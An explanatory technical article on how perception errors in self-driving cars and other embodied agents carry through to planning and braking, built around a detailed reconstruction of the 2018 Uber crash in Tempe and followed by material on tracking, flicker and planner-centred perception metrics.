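# How perception errors propagate into the actions of embodied AI agents

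## How does an embodied agent get from sensing to moving?

An embodied agent is an AI system that senses the physical world and acts in it through a vehicle or robot body. Examples include self-driving cars, warehouse robots and delivery robots. Many times a second, the agent's perception software takes in sensor data and estimates what is nearby, where it is and how it is moving. The agent moves based on this estimate, so if the estimate is wrong, the movement may be wrong too, and a fast-moving car can do a lot of harm before anyone notices the mistake.

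Most of the public evidence comes from road vehicles, because crash investigators sometimes publish what the software computed from moment to moment. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gives an unusually detailed account of a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, in which a test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, so explaining the crash requires examining the chain of processing from the sensors to the brakes.

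### From sensor data to brake commands

The conventional design is a pipeline of separate modules. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) lists them as perception, prediction, planning and control, and perception involves several steps. Each step passes a summary to the next, and a summary always leaves something out. Suppose a cyclist is riding along the right-hand edge of the road, 60 metres ahead of a self-driving car, and is about to drift left across the lane.

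Detection comes first. Uber's test car carried eleven cameras, eight radars with a range of up to 180 metres, and one lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser light, with a range of over 100 metres. Detection software picks out the part of the sensor data that stands apart from the road and typically draws a box around it, which has a position and a size. The box does not record the cyclist's backward glance or outstretched arm, although the camera image still shows them.

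The system then has to reconcile its sensors through sensor fusion, which NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), on two Ford crashes, defines as combining data from several sensors into a fuller interpretation of the surroundings. When sensors disagree, the system has to resolve the conflict. Uber's software gave priority to some sensors over others and to recent observations over older ones. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (Antonante, Veer and colleagues, 2023) describes how fusion can fail when the radar detects an obstacle ahead but the camera software misses it. The system favours the camera and rejects the radar reading as false, so the planner receives a representation of an empty road, with no record of the disagreement.

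Classification puts the object in a category. Uber's categories were vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist and "other", meaning unknown. A classifier usually produces a probability for each category, perhaps 55% bicycle, 40% pedestrian and 5% vehicle. But *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty* (Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues, 2021) reports that the typical interface passes on only the most likely category, so later stages can't distinguish a 55% bicycle from a 99% bicycle. In a large driving dataset from the company Lyft, the paper found that 2.1% of all road users changed their most likely category while under observation. One was a pedestrian waiting to cross right beside the car, whom the software labelled a car. Taking a majority vote over half a second corrected only 1–3% of the switches, so they were not mostly brief flickers. Passing on the probabilities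 would have helped little in that dataset, because they were nearly always close to 100% for a single category, even for objects whose category later changed.

Tracking links detections from successive moments into the path of one object. The stored positions are its tracking history, and they matter because a single lidar measurement gives a position but no speed. If the cyclist is half a metre further on after a tenth of a second, the speed comes out at 5 metres per second. An error of 20 centimetres in one of those two positions would make it 3 or 7 instead, which is why a longer history is worth having. Uber's system gave that history up easily. Whenever an object's category changed, NTSB found, the software ignored its earlier positions when predicting its path. (Uber changed this after the crash.)

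Many trackers estimate how uncertain each position is, but *Propagating State Uncertainty Through Trajectory Forecasting* (2021) pointed out that most forecasting methods used only the most likely value. In *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking*, Da Silva Martins, Petrovic and colleagues (2026) report that most forecasting models are still trained on clean, annotated histories, while real trackers produce jitter, missed detections and swapped identities. Their method replaces each past point with a probability distribution, which widens when the detector has low confidence or when several separate detections could plausibly be the same person.

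Path prediction estimates where the object will go next. Uber's software generated several possible paths from the object's tracking history and from a "goal" that depended on its category. The software generally gave a vehicle in a travel lane the goal of following that lane, and it could give a bicycle the same goal. Our cyclist, if newly classified, might therefore have a predicted path straight ahead, even if the last two seconds of drifting suggested otherwise. Objects in the "other" category had no goal. The software treated them as stationary and ignored them as obstacles unless they were directly in the car's path. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no explicit goal either, but the software could predict a crossing from their observed speed if it kept detecting them and classifying them as pedestrians. An object's category therefore helped determine which future paths the planner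 had to allow for.

Motion planning compares those predicted paths with the car's intended route and produces a trajectory, a series of positions and speeds for the next few seconds. It passes on only the trajectory, without the rejected alternatives or the reasons for the choice. Control then turns the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. The 40% chance that the bicycle was a pedestrian has been lost by this point, and the car will follow a plan based on a wrong category as accurately as a good one.

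*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls such interfaces brittle for roughly this reason. The main alternative is an end-to-end system, a learned network that maps images and other inputs to a planned path or driving commands, with its parts trained together for the final driving task. Many such networks still contain intermediate representations of objects and road layout, but training shapes these to serve planning. The modular design does make crashes easier to investigate, because engineers can inspect what passed between the modules. This is how investigators could reconstruct which category Uber's software had assigned at each moment.

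### How perception goes wrong

A perception system can miss an object or detect one that is not there, which engineers call a ghost or phantom. It can put an object in the wrong category (misclassification), or classify it correctly but misjudge its position or speed. It can also misjudge the agent's own state, such as its location, its speed or whether it has touched something.

Each of these has many possible causes. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) traces missed objects to models that generalise poorly, degraded sensor input and timing faults between components. It distinguishes missed objects from blind regions, which are whole areas that the sensors do not cover. Delay also causes errors, because a moving object may have changed position by the time its measurement arrives. Errors about the agent's own location can make it misplace objects that it measured correctly.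 Uber's car verified its position mainly by matching lidar measurements to a detailed map made in advance. If such a match is off by two metres, a car can place an accurately measured pedestrian on the wrong side of the curb.

These errors can overlap. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) notes that a large position error can count as both a missed object and a ghost, because the system fails to report the object at its true position and reports it somewhere empty instead. An error of about one metre can be enough to put a vehicle in the wrong lane.

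A vehicle can catch such errors while driving by comparing the object lists from two sensors. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) applies this check to the area that both sensors cover. If the counts differ, one sensor has reported an object that isn't there or the other has missed one. If matched objects are more than 2.5 metres apart, at least one position is wrong, and if their categories differ, at least one category is wrong. The comparison doesn't show which sensor is right, and it finds nothing when both make the same mistake.

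A false alarm occurs when the agent responds to a hazard that isn't there, and a miss occurs when it fails to respond to a real one. Because both terms describe the agent's response, they don't always correspond to ghosts and missed objects. A ghost on the far sidewalk may trigger no response, while a parked car that the system detects perfectly can cause a false alarm if the software wrongly predicts that it will pull out.

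Designers can usually trade misses for false alarms. If the car brakes whenever the estimated chance of a collision passes some threshold, lowering the threshold produces fewer misses and more false alarms, and raising it does the opposite. Only better evidence reduces both. Because real hazards are rare, most checks happen when there is no danger, so even a low false alarm rate can cause frequent braking. Software that checks for danger ten times a second, and wrongly finds it in one safe check out of 10,000, would brake unnecessarily about every 17 minutes.

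### From seconds to distance

Investigators usually give timings in seconds before impact. Whether a given number of seconds was enough depends on the stopping distance:

d = v*t + v^2/(2a)

A car moving at speed v covers v*t during the delay t before its brakes act, then v^2/(2a) while braking to a stop at deceleration a. Doubling the speed doubles the distance covered during the delay and quadruples the braking distance.

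At 45 mph a car travels 66 feet (20 metres) every second. Road designers are deliberately cautious and assume a slow reaction and gentle braking. The Texas Department of Transportation (TxDOT) uses a delay of 2.5 seconds and a deceleration of 11.2 feet per second squared. The table in its *Sight Distance* gives 165.4 feet of reaction distance and 194.4 feet of braking distance, a total of 359.8 feet (110 metres). The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) estimates that an average driver can stop from the same speed in about 200 feet, and puts normal reaction times at 0.75 to 1.5 seconds.

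A computer can react faster than that, but the car still needs room to brake. Uber limited its system's braking to 7 metres per second squared and the rate at which braking could build up to 5 metres per second cubed, so full braking took 1.4 seconds to arrive. Stopping from 45 mph would therefore take roughly 139 feet (42 metres), compared with about 95 feet (29 metres) if full braking began immediately. A car at a steady 45 mph covers 139 feet in 2.1 seconds, so with less warning than that, the system could not stop short of a stationary obstacle within its own limits. Braking could still reduce the impact speed or give a moving obstacle time to get clear.

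### Who is driving, and who investigates

The standard scale of driving automation, developed by the engineering body SAE International, runs from Level 0 to Level 5. The US vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has adopted it. The most important boundary is between Levels 2 and 3.

At Level 2, partial automation, the system steers and controls speed continuously, but the driver remains fully responsible for driving, according to NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*. The driver must watch the road, spot hazards and notice when the automation fails. This is true even of Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways. NHTSA states that every vehicle on sale in the United States requires the driver's full attention at all times.

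An automated driving system (ADS) is meant to perform the whole driving task. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) applies the term to Levels 3 to 5. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over when the system prompts them. Level 4 needs no driver within a limited service area, and Level 5 needs none anywhere. These levels describe what a system is designed to do, not how well it does it. The Tempe car doesn't quite fit the scale, because Uber designed its ADS to do all the driving on routes the company had mapped, but an employee sat behind the wheel to supervise the system while it was still in development.

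Automatic emergency braking (AEB) brakes when a collision is near and the driver has not responded enough. It is not a separate level of driving automation, and a car with no other automation can have it. In an automated driving system (ADS), avoiding crashes is part of the driving task the system performs.

Two US federal bodies produce most of the official evidence about failures, and their documents carry different weight. The NTSB investigates accidents, determines their probable cause and recommends changes, but cannot order them. It does not assign fault or blame, and federal law bars the use of its accident reports in civil suits for damages. According to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which often receives NTSB recommendations, a recipient must reply formally but need not comply. NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* says that closing a recommendation usually takes several years.

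NHTSA has the legal powers that the NTSB lacks. It regulates vehicle design and performance, while the states regulate human drivers and how vehicles operate on their roads. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards. NHTSA also investigates possible defects and oversees recalls, in which the manufacturer must provide a free remedy. According to NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls*, the agency aims to finish a preliminary evaluation within eight months and a more thorough engineering analysis within 18 months. It opens an investigation after seeing signs of a defect trend, to determine whether the defect poses an unreasonable risk that may warrant a recall. An open investigation doesn't mean that NHTSA has found such a risk, and it can end without a recall.

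## How did a car that detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds ahead still hit her?

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, 380 feet south of the nearest crosswalk. She was crossing from a wide median where decorative brickwork looked like a footpath, although signs directed pedestrians to the crosswalk. The road was dry and the streetlights were on. Uber's test car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself north in the right-hand through lane at just under the 45 mph limit. The employee supervising it was looking down at her phone, and the NTSB later named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash.

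The car's system first detected Herzberg about 350 feet ahead and tracked her until the collision, but it never predicted that she would walk across its lane. It registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, when she was already in the car's path, and Uber's emergency rules then restricted braking.

### What the car recorded

The NTSB published the software's output as a table, condensed here. Each row's category and predicted path stayed the same until the next row.

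| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Category | Predicted path | System action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (from radar) | None | Estimated the object's speed |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (from lidar, as in all later rows) | Static | Treated it as a new object with no history |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static | Dropped the history at the change of category |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the left through lane, beside the car | None |
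| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternated between vehicle and other | Alternated between static and left through lane | Dropped the history at each change |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static | Dropped the history again |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left through lane | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the car's path | Planned to steer around it on the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's own lane, fully in its path | Could no longer steer around it; began action suppression |
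| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's own lane, fully in its path | Ended action suppression, sounded an alert, planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Disengaged when the operator turned the wheel |

By 3.6 seconds before impact, the car had a plan to slow down for a right turn at the next intersection, so its falling speeds near the end don't show that it was braking for Herzberg. The emergency slowdown came so late that the NTSB could not tell whether it began before the operator took over. There is therefore no clear evidence that the software braked for her at all. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

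Most of this evidence came from Uber. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the technical report behind the table, lists an Uber executive and a Volvo adviser as members of the group that examined the automation. Investigators built the timeline from data and a playback of the sensor information that Uber supplied. Uber's data on the car's motion matched the recordings from Volvo's own modules. The categories and predicted paths existed only in Uber's software, so investigators had no second recording to check them against.

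The system reported no sensor or software faults during the trip and, as far as the records show, operated as Uber had designed it to.

### Why the predicted path stayed wrong

Rough arithmetic shows how predictable Herzberg's movement was. The left through lane begins about 20 feet from the median. The NTSB put her 10 feet from the median at 5.6 seconds before impact and just inside that lane at 3.9 seconds, so she was covering nearly 6 feet per second, a brisk walk. At that speed and in the same direction, she would enter the car's lane about 1.5 seconds before impact and be a couple of feet to the right of its centre when the car arrived. This matches the record, in which the software first placed her partly in the car's lane at 1.5 seconds and the damage to the car was slightly towards the passenger side.

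This calculation suggests that two positions 1.7 seconds apart were enough to predict the collision almost 4 seconds ahead, without classifying the object. However, it uses rounded positions and hindsight, and a real tracker has to handle noisy measurements.

Whenever Uber's software changed an object's category, it stopped using the object's earlier positions, so it could not compare them with new ones. Radar had estimated Herzberg's speed 5.6 seconds before impact, but when lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, the software treated her as a new object and could not determine her velocity. Lidar then tracked her for a second as she walked about 6 feet, but the software stopped using that data when it changed her category to "vehicle" at 4.2 seconds. By 3.9 seconds, it again had enough history to predict her movement. It then began changing her category repeatedly, and each change returned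 the prediction to "static".

Flickering, the best-known part of this crash, can't fully explain it. From 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, the category stayed at "bicycle". The software built up about a second of unbroken history as Herzberg crossed much of the left lane, yet it kept predicting that the bicycle would travel along the lane. It seems to have given more weight to the goal it assigned to bicycles than to her observed motion. NTSB notes that prediction drew on many factors that its table leaves out, so we can't tell exactly how the software weighed them. But even if the software had kept her old positions each time the category changed, it might still have predicted her path wrongly if it assumed that bicycles follow lanes.

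At 1.5 seconds before impact, the rule for "other" objects led the car's software to treat Herzberg as stationary, because it had no goal or history for her. The software therefore planned to pass her on the right. She was walking from left to right, into the gap it planned to use, and the plan lasted only 0.3 seconds.

Even the prediction that triggered the emergency was probably wrong. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software again classified Herzberg as a bicycle with no tracking history, but this time she was in the car's lane and the software assigned her a goal. If that goal was the usual one, the software was predicting that she would ride along the lane ahead of the car. It registered a collision course because of where she already was, and it still did not predict that she would keep crossing.

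Classifying her as a pedestrian might have saved her if the software had done so early and kept that classification. Away from a crosswalk, it could predict that a pedestrian would cross only from her observed speed. Switching to "pedestrian" 2.6 seconds before impact would have discarded the history needed to estimate that speed, just as switching to "bicycle" did.

Accounts of this limitation differ. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash* reported that the system could not classify anyone as a pedestrian unless they were near a crosswalk. One sentence in NTSB's final report seems to support this by attributing the failure to classify Herzberg to the lack of a crosswalk. But the report also states that the system could detect and identify pedestrians but would not give them the goal of crossing midblock. The second reading fits the detailed description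 of the software better. It does not explain why the classifier never chose "pedestrian" for a woman pushing a bicycle, and the published data list the classifier's outputs without the reasons for them.

People often cross away from crosswalks, so this was a large gap. In *From Data to Road Safety Advancing Car-to-Pedestrian AEB Test Scenarios*, Petersson, Ryrberg and colleagues studied crashes in which a car and a pedestrian cross each other's paths in straight lines, as happened in Tempe. In their German data, 62% of these crashes happened where there was no designated crossing, compared with 37% in a set of fatal Swedish crashes. Uber knew about the hazard, since it trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, and the operators told investigators that they encountered jaywalkers on the road.

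Safety engineers were criticising the design before the final report came out. On a mailing list for the field, Peter Ladkin pointed out that if the software restarts an object's trajectory every time it changes the object's category, it can't apply a rule to avoid anything on a collision course. Driscoll (2019) replied in *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, questioning the field's preoccupation with categories. Driscoll argued that only two currently matter: things a car must not hit, and things it can safely hit, such as windblown snow or plastic bags.

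Categories help most when an object's past motion reveals little about its future. A person standing at the curb and a mailbox beside them are both still, but only the person may step into the road. Herzberg, however, was already moving steadily towards the car's lane. Her motion was better evidence than any of the categories, but the software repeatedly discarded it or gave it too little weight.

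### What happened in the last 1.2 seconds

Uber defined an emergency as any situation where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. When the software detected an emergency, it began "action suppression", withholding braking for one second, or until the operator took control, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The NTSB reports that Uber added this rule because it worried that false alarms could cause extreme manoeuvres.

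Uber relied on the operator to handle emergencies, but the system did not alert her when action suppression began, 1.2 seconds before impact. The alert sounded a second later, with 0.2 seconds left. (IEEE Spectrum's article places the alert at the start of suppression, but the final report contradicts this.) An alert at the start might not have saved Herzberg, since a driver can need 1.2 seconds just to react, but it would have given the operator some chance to brake or steer.

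When the second was up, the car would brake as hard as Uber's limits allowed if the hazard remained and such braking could still prevent the collision. If it could not, the system would sound the alert and slow the car gradually, without braking hard to make the collision less severe. In Tempe, braking within the limits could no longer prevent the collision, so this second rule applied.

The two rules made each other worse. Action suppression began only when the car already needed to brake harder than Uber allowed. The car then kept its speed for a second, which left it less room to stop, so if the obstacle stayed where it was, the car needed to brake even harder. Hard braking could follow only if something had changed, for example if the obstacle had moved or the software had revised its estimate. In a real emergency with a stationary obstacle and an inattentive operator, the design led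 almost inevitably to a gradual slowdown and a crash.

Removing the one-second delay would not have been enough. By 1.2 seconds before impact, the collision was already unavoidable within Uber's limits, so the system would have gone straight to the alert and the gradual slowdown. Uber would also have had to drop the rule against braking to soften a crash.

Older accounts of the crash describe the braking differently. NTSB's *Preliminary Report* said that the software called for emergency braking 1.3 seconds before impact, and gave the threshold for an emergency as 6.5 metres per second squared. Citing Uber, it also said that emergency braking was not enabled at all under computer control. The final report replaced these details with the 1.2 seconds, 7 metres per second squared and more complicated rules described above.

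The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a planned action could be reasonable in a system still under development, where false alarms are expected. It objected to combining that delay with not braking when a crash was unavoidable. Together, they removed protection when the software had made a mistake and the operator had missed it.

### How much warning the brakes needed

Uber's braking limits set a deadline for recognising the hazard. The car was doing 44.6 mph (19.9 metres per second) 2.5 seconds before impact, and its stopping distance from that speed is

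d = v*T - j*T^3/6 + (v - j*T^2/2)^2/(2a)

Here v is the starting speed, a and j are Uber's limits on braking and on how fast braking builds up, and T is the time to reach full braking (a/j, or 1.4 seconds). The first two terms give the distance covered while braking builds up, about 25.6 metres. By then the car has slowed to 15 metres per second and needs another 16.2 metres to stop. The total is about 42 metres, which a car at a steady 44.6 mph covers in 2.1 seconds.

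To stop in time within Uber's limits, the software had to recognise a hazard by about 2.1 seconds before impact. This assumes a level road, no delay in the brakes and no braking already under way. At that moment, the software classified her as a bicycle and predicted that she would travel along the next lane, clear of the car. Its classification had stopped changing half a second earlier.

Uber's system suppressed action for a second only when stopping in time would have exceeded its limits, so if it had recognised the hazard 3 seconds ahead, it could have braked straight away. The deadline would move back to 3.1 seconds, in the middle of the flickering, only if the system paused before every hard stop.

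Braking after the 2.1-second deadline could still have made the impact less severe or given Herzberg time to get out of the car's path. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 43.2 mph and, based on the recorded speeds, was about 22 metres from her. The estimates below show how much braking from that point would have helped. They assume that braking starts from zero at that moment and that the car stays in its lane, and they could be off by 1 or 2 mph.

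| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at the point of impact |
|---|---|
| What happened: slowing for the turn | 39 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s^2, building up at 5 m/s^3 (Uber's limits) | About 35 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s^2, building up at 20 m/s^3 (Uber's later build-up limit) | About 24 mph |
| 7 m/s^2 immediately | About 18 mph |
| 9 m/s^2 immediately | Stops about a metre short |

The last row uses 0.92 g, the deceleration that Tempe police calculated the car could achieve on that road. Real brakes take time to reach full force, so the row is a physical limit, not a realistic outcome. It shows that when the software registered the emergency, the car still had barely enough road to stop, though not within the limits Uber had set.

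The limit on how quickly braking could build up mattered more than the limit on braking force. At 5 metres per second cubed, braking would have been approaching full strength only as the car reached Herzberg, so the impact speed would have fallen by just 4 mph. If the braking had been added to the slowing already under way for the turn, the impact speed would have been about 32 mph. With full braking from the start, the car would have hit her at about 18 mph, with roughly a fifth of the energy it actually had. It would also have arrived 0.4 seconds later, giving her time to walk about another 2 feet, which may not have been enough to get her and the bicycle clear.

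Action suppression delayed braking by a second, but under Uber's other limits, braking a second earlier would have slowed the car by only a few more miles per hour. The software's wrong path predictions mattered much more, because it made them while the car still had room to stop comfortably.

### What Volvo's braking system might have done

The XC90 came from the factory with Volvo's City Safety, a collision warning and automatic emergency braking (AEB) system that could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber's car switched it off whenever the self-driving system took control.

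Uber and Volvo gave NTSB two reasons for switching off City Safety. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals, and the brake module had no way to prioritise commands if both systems tried to brake. Ladkin, though critical of the rest of the design, had some sympathy with this decision. Engineers who leave two safety systems running must analyse every way they could interact, which can be an enormous task. If they switch one off, the remaining system will handle some situations worse. Uber's replacement was weaker in at least one respect, since City Safety would brake to reduce the severity of a crash.

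Volvo simulated what its system would have done, using the car's known position and speed and 20 versions of Herzberg's walk with different speeds and crossing angles. The system identified her as on a collision course at 50 metres, warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began braking at 1.4 seconds. Assuming the driver did nothing, the car slowed enough for her to walk out of its path in 17 of the 20 versions. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

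Volvo, the car's manufacturer, ran this simulation and assumed that the sensors worked ideally. It also assumed that Herzberg walked in a straight line at a constant speed, which seems close to what she did. The assumption about the sensors is harder to accept for a dark road. To detect her as simulated, the camera needed a clear view at 50 metres, 2.5 seconds before impact, but in the recording from Uber's forward camera she becomes visible only about 2 seconds before impact. The comparison is imperfect because Volvo's camera was a different device, and because investigators found that people at the site could see much better than a separate video from a forward-facing dashboard camera suggested. A late detection would have been more likely to affect the warning than the braking, which wasn't due until 1.4 seconds before impact.

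The system's stated limits also cast doubt on the simulated result. Its pedestrian function worked at speeds up to 43 mph and could reduce the car's speed by up to 28 mph. The car was going slightly faster than 43 mph when the simulated braking began, and it would have had to slow by more than 33 mph to hit Herzberg at under 10 mph.

Physical tests partly support the simulation. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, sent a standard 2017 XC90 towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle, at the speed of the Tempe car. The car avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. In earlier tests by Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, a 2017 Volvo S90 with the same generation of technology travelled at up to 37 mph and avoided an adult crossing the road. Claims Journal (2018) reported that David Zuby, research chief at the US Insurance Institute for Highway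 Safety, also believed that Volvo's system would have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

However, these systems tend to perform better on test tracks than on real roads. Petersson and colleagues, who include a researcher at Volvo Cars, cite studies of real crashes in which driver assistance improved safety only to a limited extent for pedestrians and other vulnerable road users. They also cite tests in which performance fell as conditions became more realistic, such as with varied clothing, lighting and weather. Herzberg was wearing a dark coat at night, and her bicycle had no side reflectors.

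The case for City Safety holds even if the figure of 17 out of 20 is not exact. Even if it had detected her a little late, it would probably still have braked harder than Uber's system, which barely braked at all. It would also have provided a second assessment of the same object, from software that did not share Uber's categories or its rule about tracking history.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018. By then it had changed each of the rules that contributed to the crash. According to the NTSB, the software kept an object's earlier positions when its category changed, and could predict that a pedestrian would cross midblock. Uber shortened action suppression in stages and then removed it. The car would brake hard even when that would only make a crash less severe, and could increase its braking force four times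 as fast.

If Uber kept the maximum deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, then by the same arithmetic the faster build-up shortens the stopping distance at 44.6 mph from 42 metres to about 32. To stop in time, the car would then have to recognise a hazard at least 1.6 seconds before impact, instead of 2.1.

Volvo's system now stayed on as well. Uber moved its radars to a different frequency, and the two companies decided which system would have priority when both tried to brake. They resolved these technical obstacles to running the systems together within nine months of the crash.

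When investigators asked what difference its changes would have made in Tempe, Uber ran the crash's sensor data through a September 2018 version of its software. This version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian at 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross into the car's path. It would have started braking more than 4 seconds before impact. Stopping the car from that distance would have required a steady deceleration of about 2.6 metres per second squared, well under half the maximum Uber allowed.

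The result fits the timeline, because the new software acted while the car still had plenty of time. But it doesn't show which change would have saved Herzberg. NTSB notes that the September software changed more than these rules, and the new version classified her correctly within about a second of first detecting her, which the old one never did. A better classifier might therefore account for much of the improvement. We would need to run the old classifier with the new rules to find out whether the car could have avoided her even while it kept changing its classification of her.

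Uber's developers had already spent months studying the crash used in this test, and software that handles it may still fail with a different pedestrian. Replaying one emergency also doesn't measure how often the new rules would make the car brake unnecessarily. Uber told investigators that false alarms had not increased since it removed action suppression. But by then the company was testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, where the car could stop in about 11 metres under the new limits. The software could therefore let an obstacle get much closer before braking, which gave it more time to rule out false alarms than it would have had at 45 mph on Mill Avenue.

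## Which perception errors change what the agent does?

Uber's software repeatedly misclassified Elaine Herzberg, but a misclassification does harm only through what the planner does with it. Many perception errors change nothing, as when a car mistakes a cyclist for a pedestrian but still brakes in time. An error's effect depends on where the object is, how long the error lasts and what the car is doing. The usual accuracy scores take little or no account of these factors.

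### What accuracy scores leave out

Researchers usually grade a detector by its average precision. They count a detection as correct if its box overlaps enough with one drawn by a human annotator. They then average the detector's precision (the share of its detections that are correct) over different levels of recall (the share of real objects it detects).

A detector's miss rate doesn't show whether the missed objects were in the car's path. In a test of 100 frames with 20 objects in each, a detector that misses a person in front of the car for 10 frames has missed 10 objects out of 2,000, or 0.5%. Missing a distant parked car for 10 frames gives the same rate. Benchmarks often average over categories, which changes the weights but still doesn't account for whether an object is in the way. These scores also ignore the order of the frames, so ten scattered misses count the same as ten in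 a row. At ten frames a second, ten misses in a row last one second, and a car going 45 mph travels 20 metres in that second.

A frame-by-frame score can be higher for less stable output. *WASABI* (2026) describes a lane tracker that withholds each new lane until it has matched that lane three times in a row. Turning tracking off raised the detection score slightly, from 0.412 to 0.422, because the system no longer held lanes back. Measuring stability alone isn't enough either. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) scores how consistently a traffic sign recognition system labels each sign over time, and notes that a system that always gives the same wrong label scores 100%.

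### How flickering delays a prediction

A simple model shows why the order of errors matters. Suppose a tracker needs n consecutive frames with one label before it can estimate an object's velocity, and each frame breaks the run with probability p, independently of the others. Write q for 1 - p, and E_k for the expected number of frames needed to get k in a row. Extending a run from k-1 to k takes one more frame, and with probability p that frame sends the tracker back to the start:

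E_k = E_(k-1) + 1 + p*E_k, so E_k = (E_(k-1) + 1)/q

Starting from E_0 = 0, this gives

E_n = 1/q + 1/q^2 + ... + 1/q^n = (1 - q^n)/(p*q^n)

The table shows the result for n = 5 at ten frames a second.

| Chance that a frame breaks the run | Expected frames | Expected wait | Distance covered at 45 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.5 s | 10 m |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 0.7 s | 14 m |
| 0.2 | 10.3 | 1.0 s | 21 m |
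| 0.3 | 16.5 | 1.7 s | 33 m |
| 0.5 | 62 | 6.2 s | 125 m |

The wait grows much faster than the error rate. In Tempe, the car had 3.5 seconds between first detecting Herzberg and the last moment it could have stopped within Uber's limits. The chance that this tracker would still be waiting after 3.5 seconds is less than 1% at p = 0.2, but 58% at p = 0.5. (These are illustrative numbers, not Uber's settings.) The formula assumes that a frame that breaks a run doesn't count toward the next run. If it counts as the first frame of a new run under its new label, the average wait at p = 0.5 falls to 3.1 seconds, which is still longer than the time available in many emergencies.

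Real errors often cluster because glare or a loose connection can affect many frames in a row. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) presents a toolkit that, for this reason, simulates sensor faults in bursts of consecutive frames. During a silent failure, the simulated camera repeats the last good image, while the simulated lidar returns no points.

Clustering can shorten the average wait, because good frames cluster too. If half of all frames are bad but they come in bursts averaging one second, the expected wait is about 1.6 seconds, down from 6.2 with independent errors. The danger is an occasional long burst. If only 20% of frames are bad, in bursts averaging three seconds, the expected wait is 1.2 seconds, close to the 1.0 seconds for independent errors, but the chance of still waiting after 3.5 seconds rises from under 1% to more than 7%.

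If a tracker keeps an object's history across labels, it has five positions after five frames, or 0.5 seconds, however often the label changes. Missed detections still delay the tracker because those frames give it no position, but if it keeps the earlier positions, it needs only n/q frames on average to collect n positions. When half the detections are missed (p = 0.5), that takes one second, compared with 6.2 seconds if the tracker starts over after each miss.

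A tracker also needs a rule for how long to keep an object that it no longer detects. *Albireo* (2026), on detecting objects in video with limited computing power, describes how a single missed frame can delete a confirmed object, which must then be detected several times before it reappears in the output. The paper's fix is to keep a confirmed object through up to two missed frames in a row if the last real detection was confident enough. If each frame independently has a 20% chance of being a miss, the chance of losing such an object to a run of misses starting at the next frame falls from 20% to 0.8%, because it now takes three misses in a row. Bridging longer gaps would preserve more real objects, but it would also keep objects that aren't there in the output for longer.

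### Scoring perception by its effect on the plan

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed grading a detector by how much its errors change the car's plan. They run the same planner twice, once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and compare the results using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

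PKL = sum over d of KL( p(x_(t+d) | true objects) || p(x_(t+d) | detected objects) )

KL(P || Q) = sum of P*log(P/Q)

Here x_(t+d) is the car's own position d seconds after the current time t. The planner is a neural network trained on about 1.2 million recorded vehicle paths. It takes in a map and the objects from the past two seconds, and estimates the probability that the car will be in each 0.3-metre-wide cell of the ground around it, at quarter-second steps up to about four seconds ahead. A perfect detector scores 0, and higher scores are worse.

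In a simplified example, the plan has only two possible outcomes, stopping and driving on. Given the true objects, the planner assigns stopping a 90% chance. If the detector misses a pedestrian in the road and that chance falls to 10%, the divergence is 0.9\*ln(9) + 0.1\*ln(1/9), or about 1.76. If it misses a distant parked car and the chance falls to 89%, the divergence is about 0.0005, more than 3,000 times smaller.

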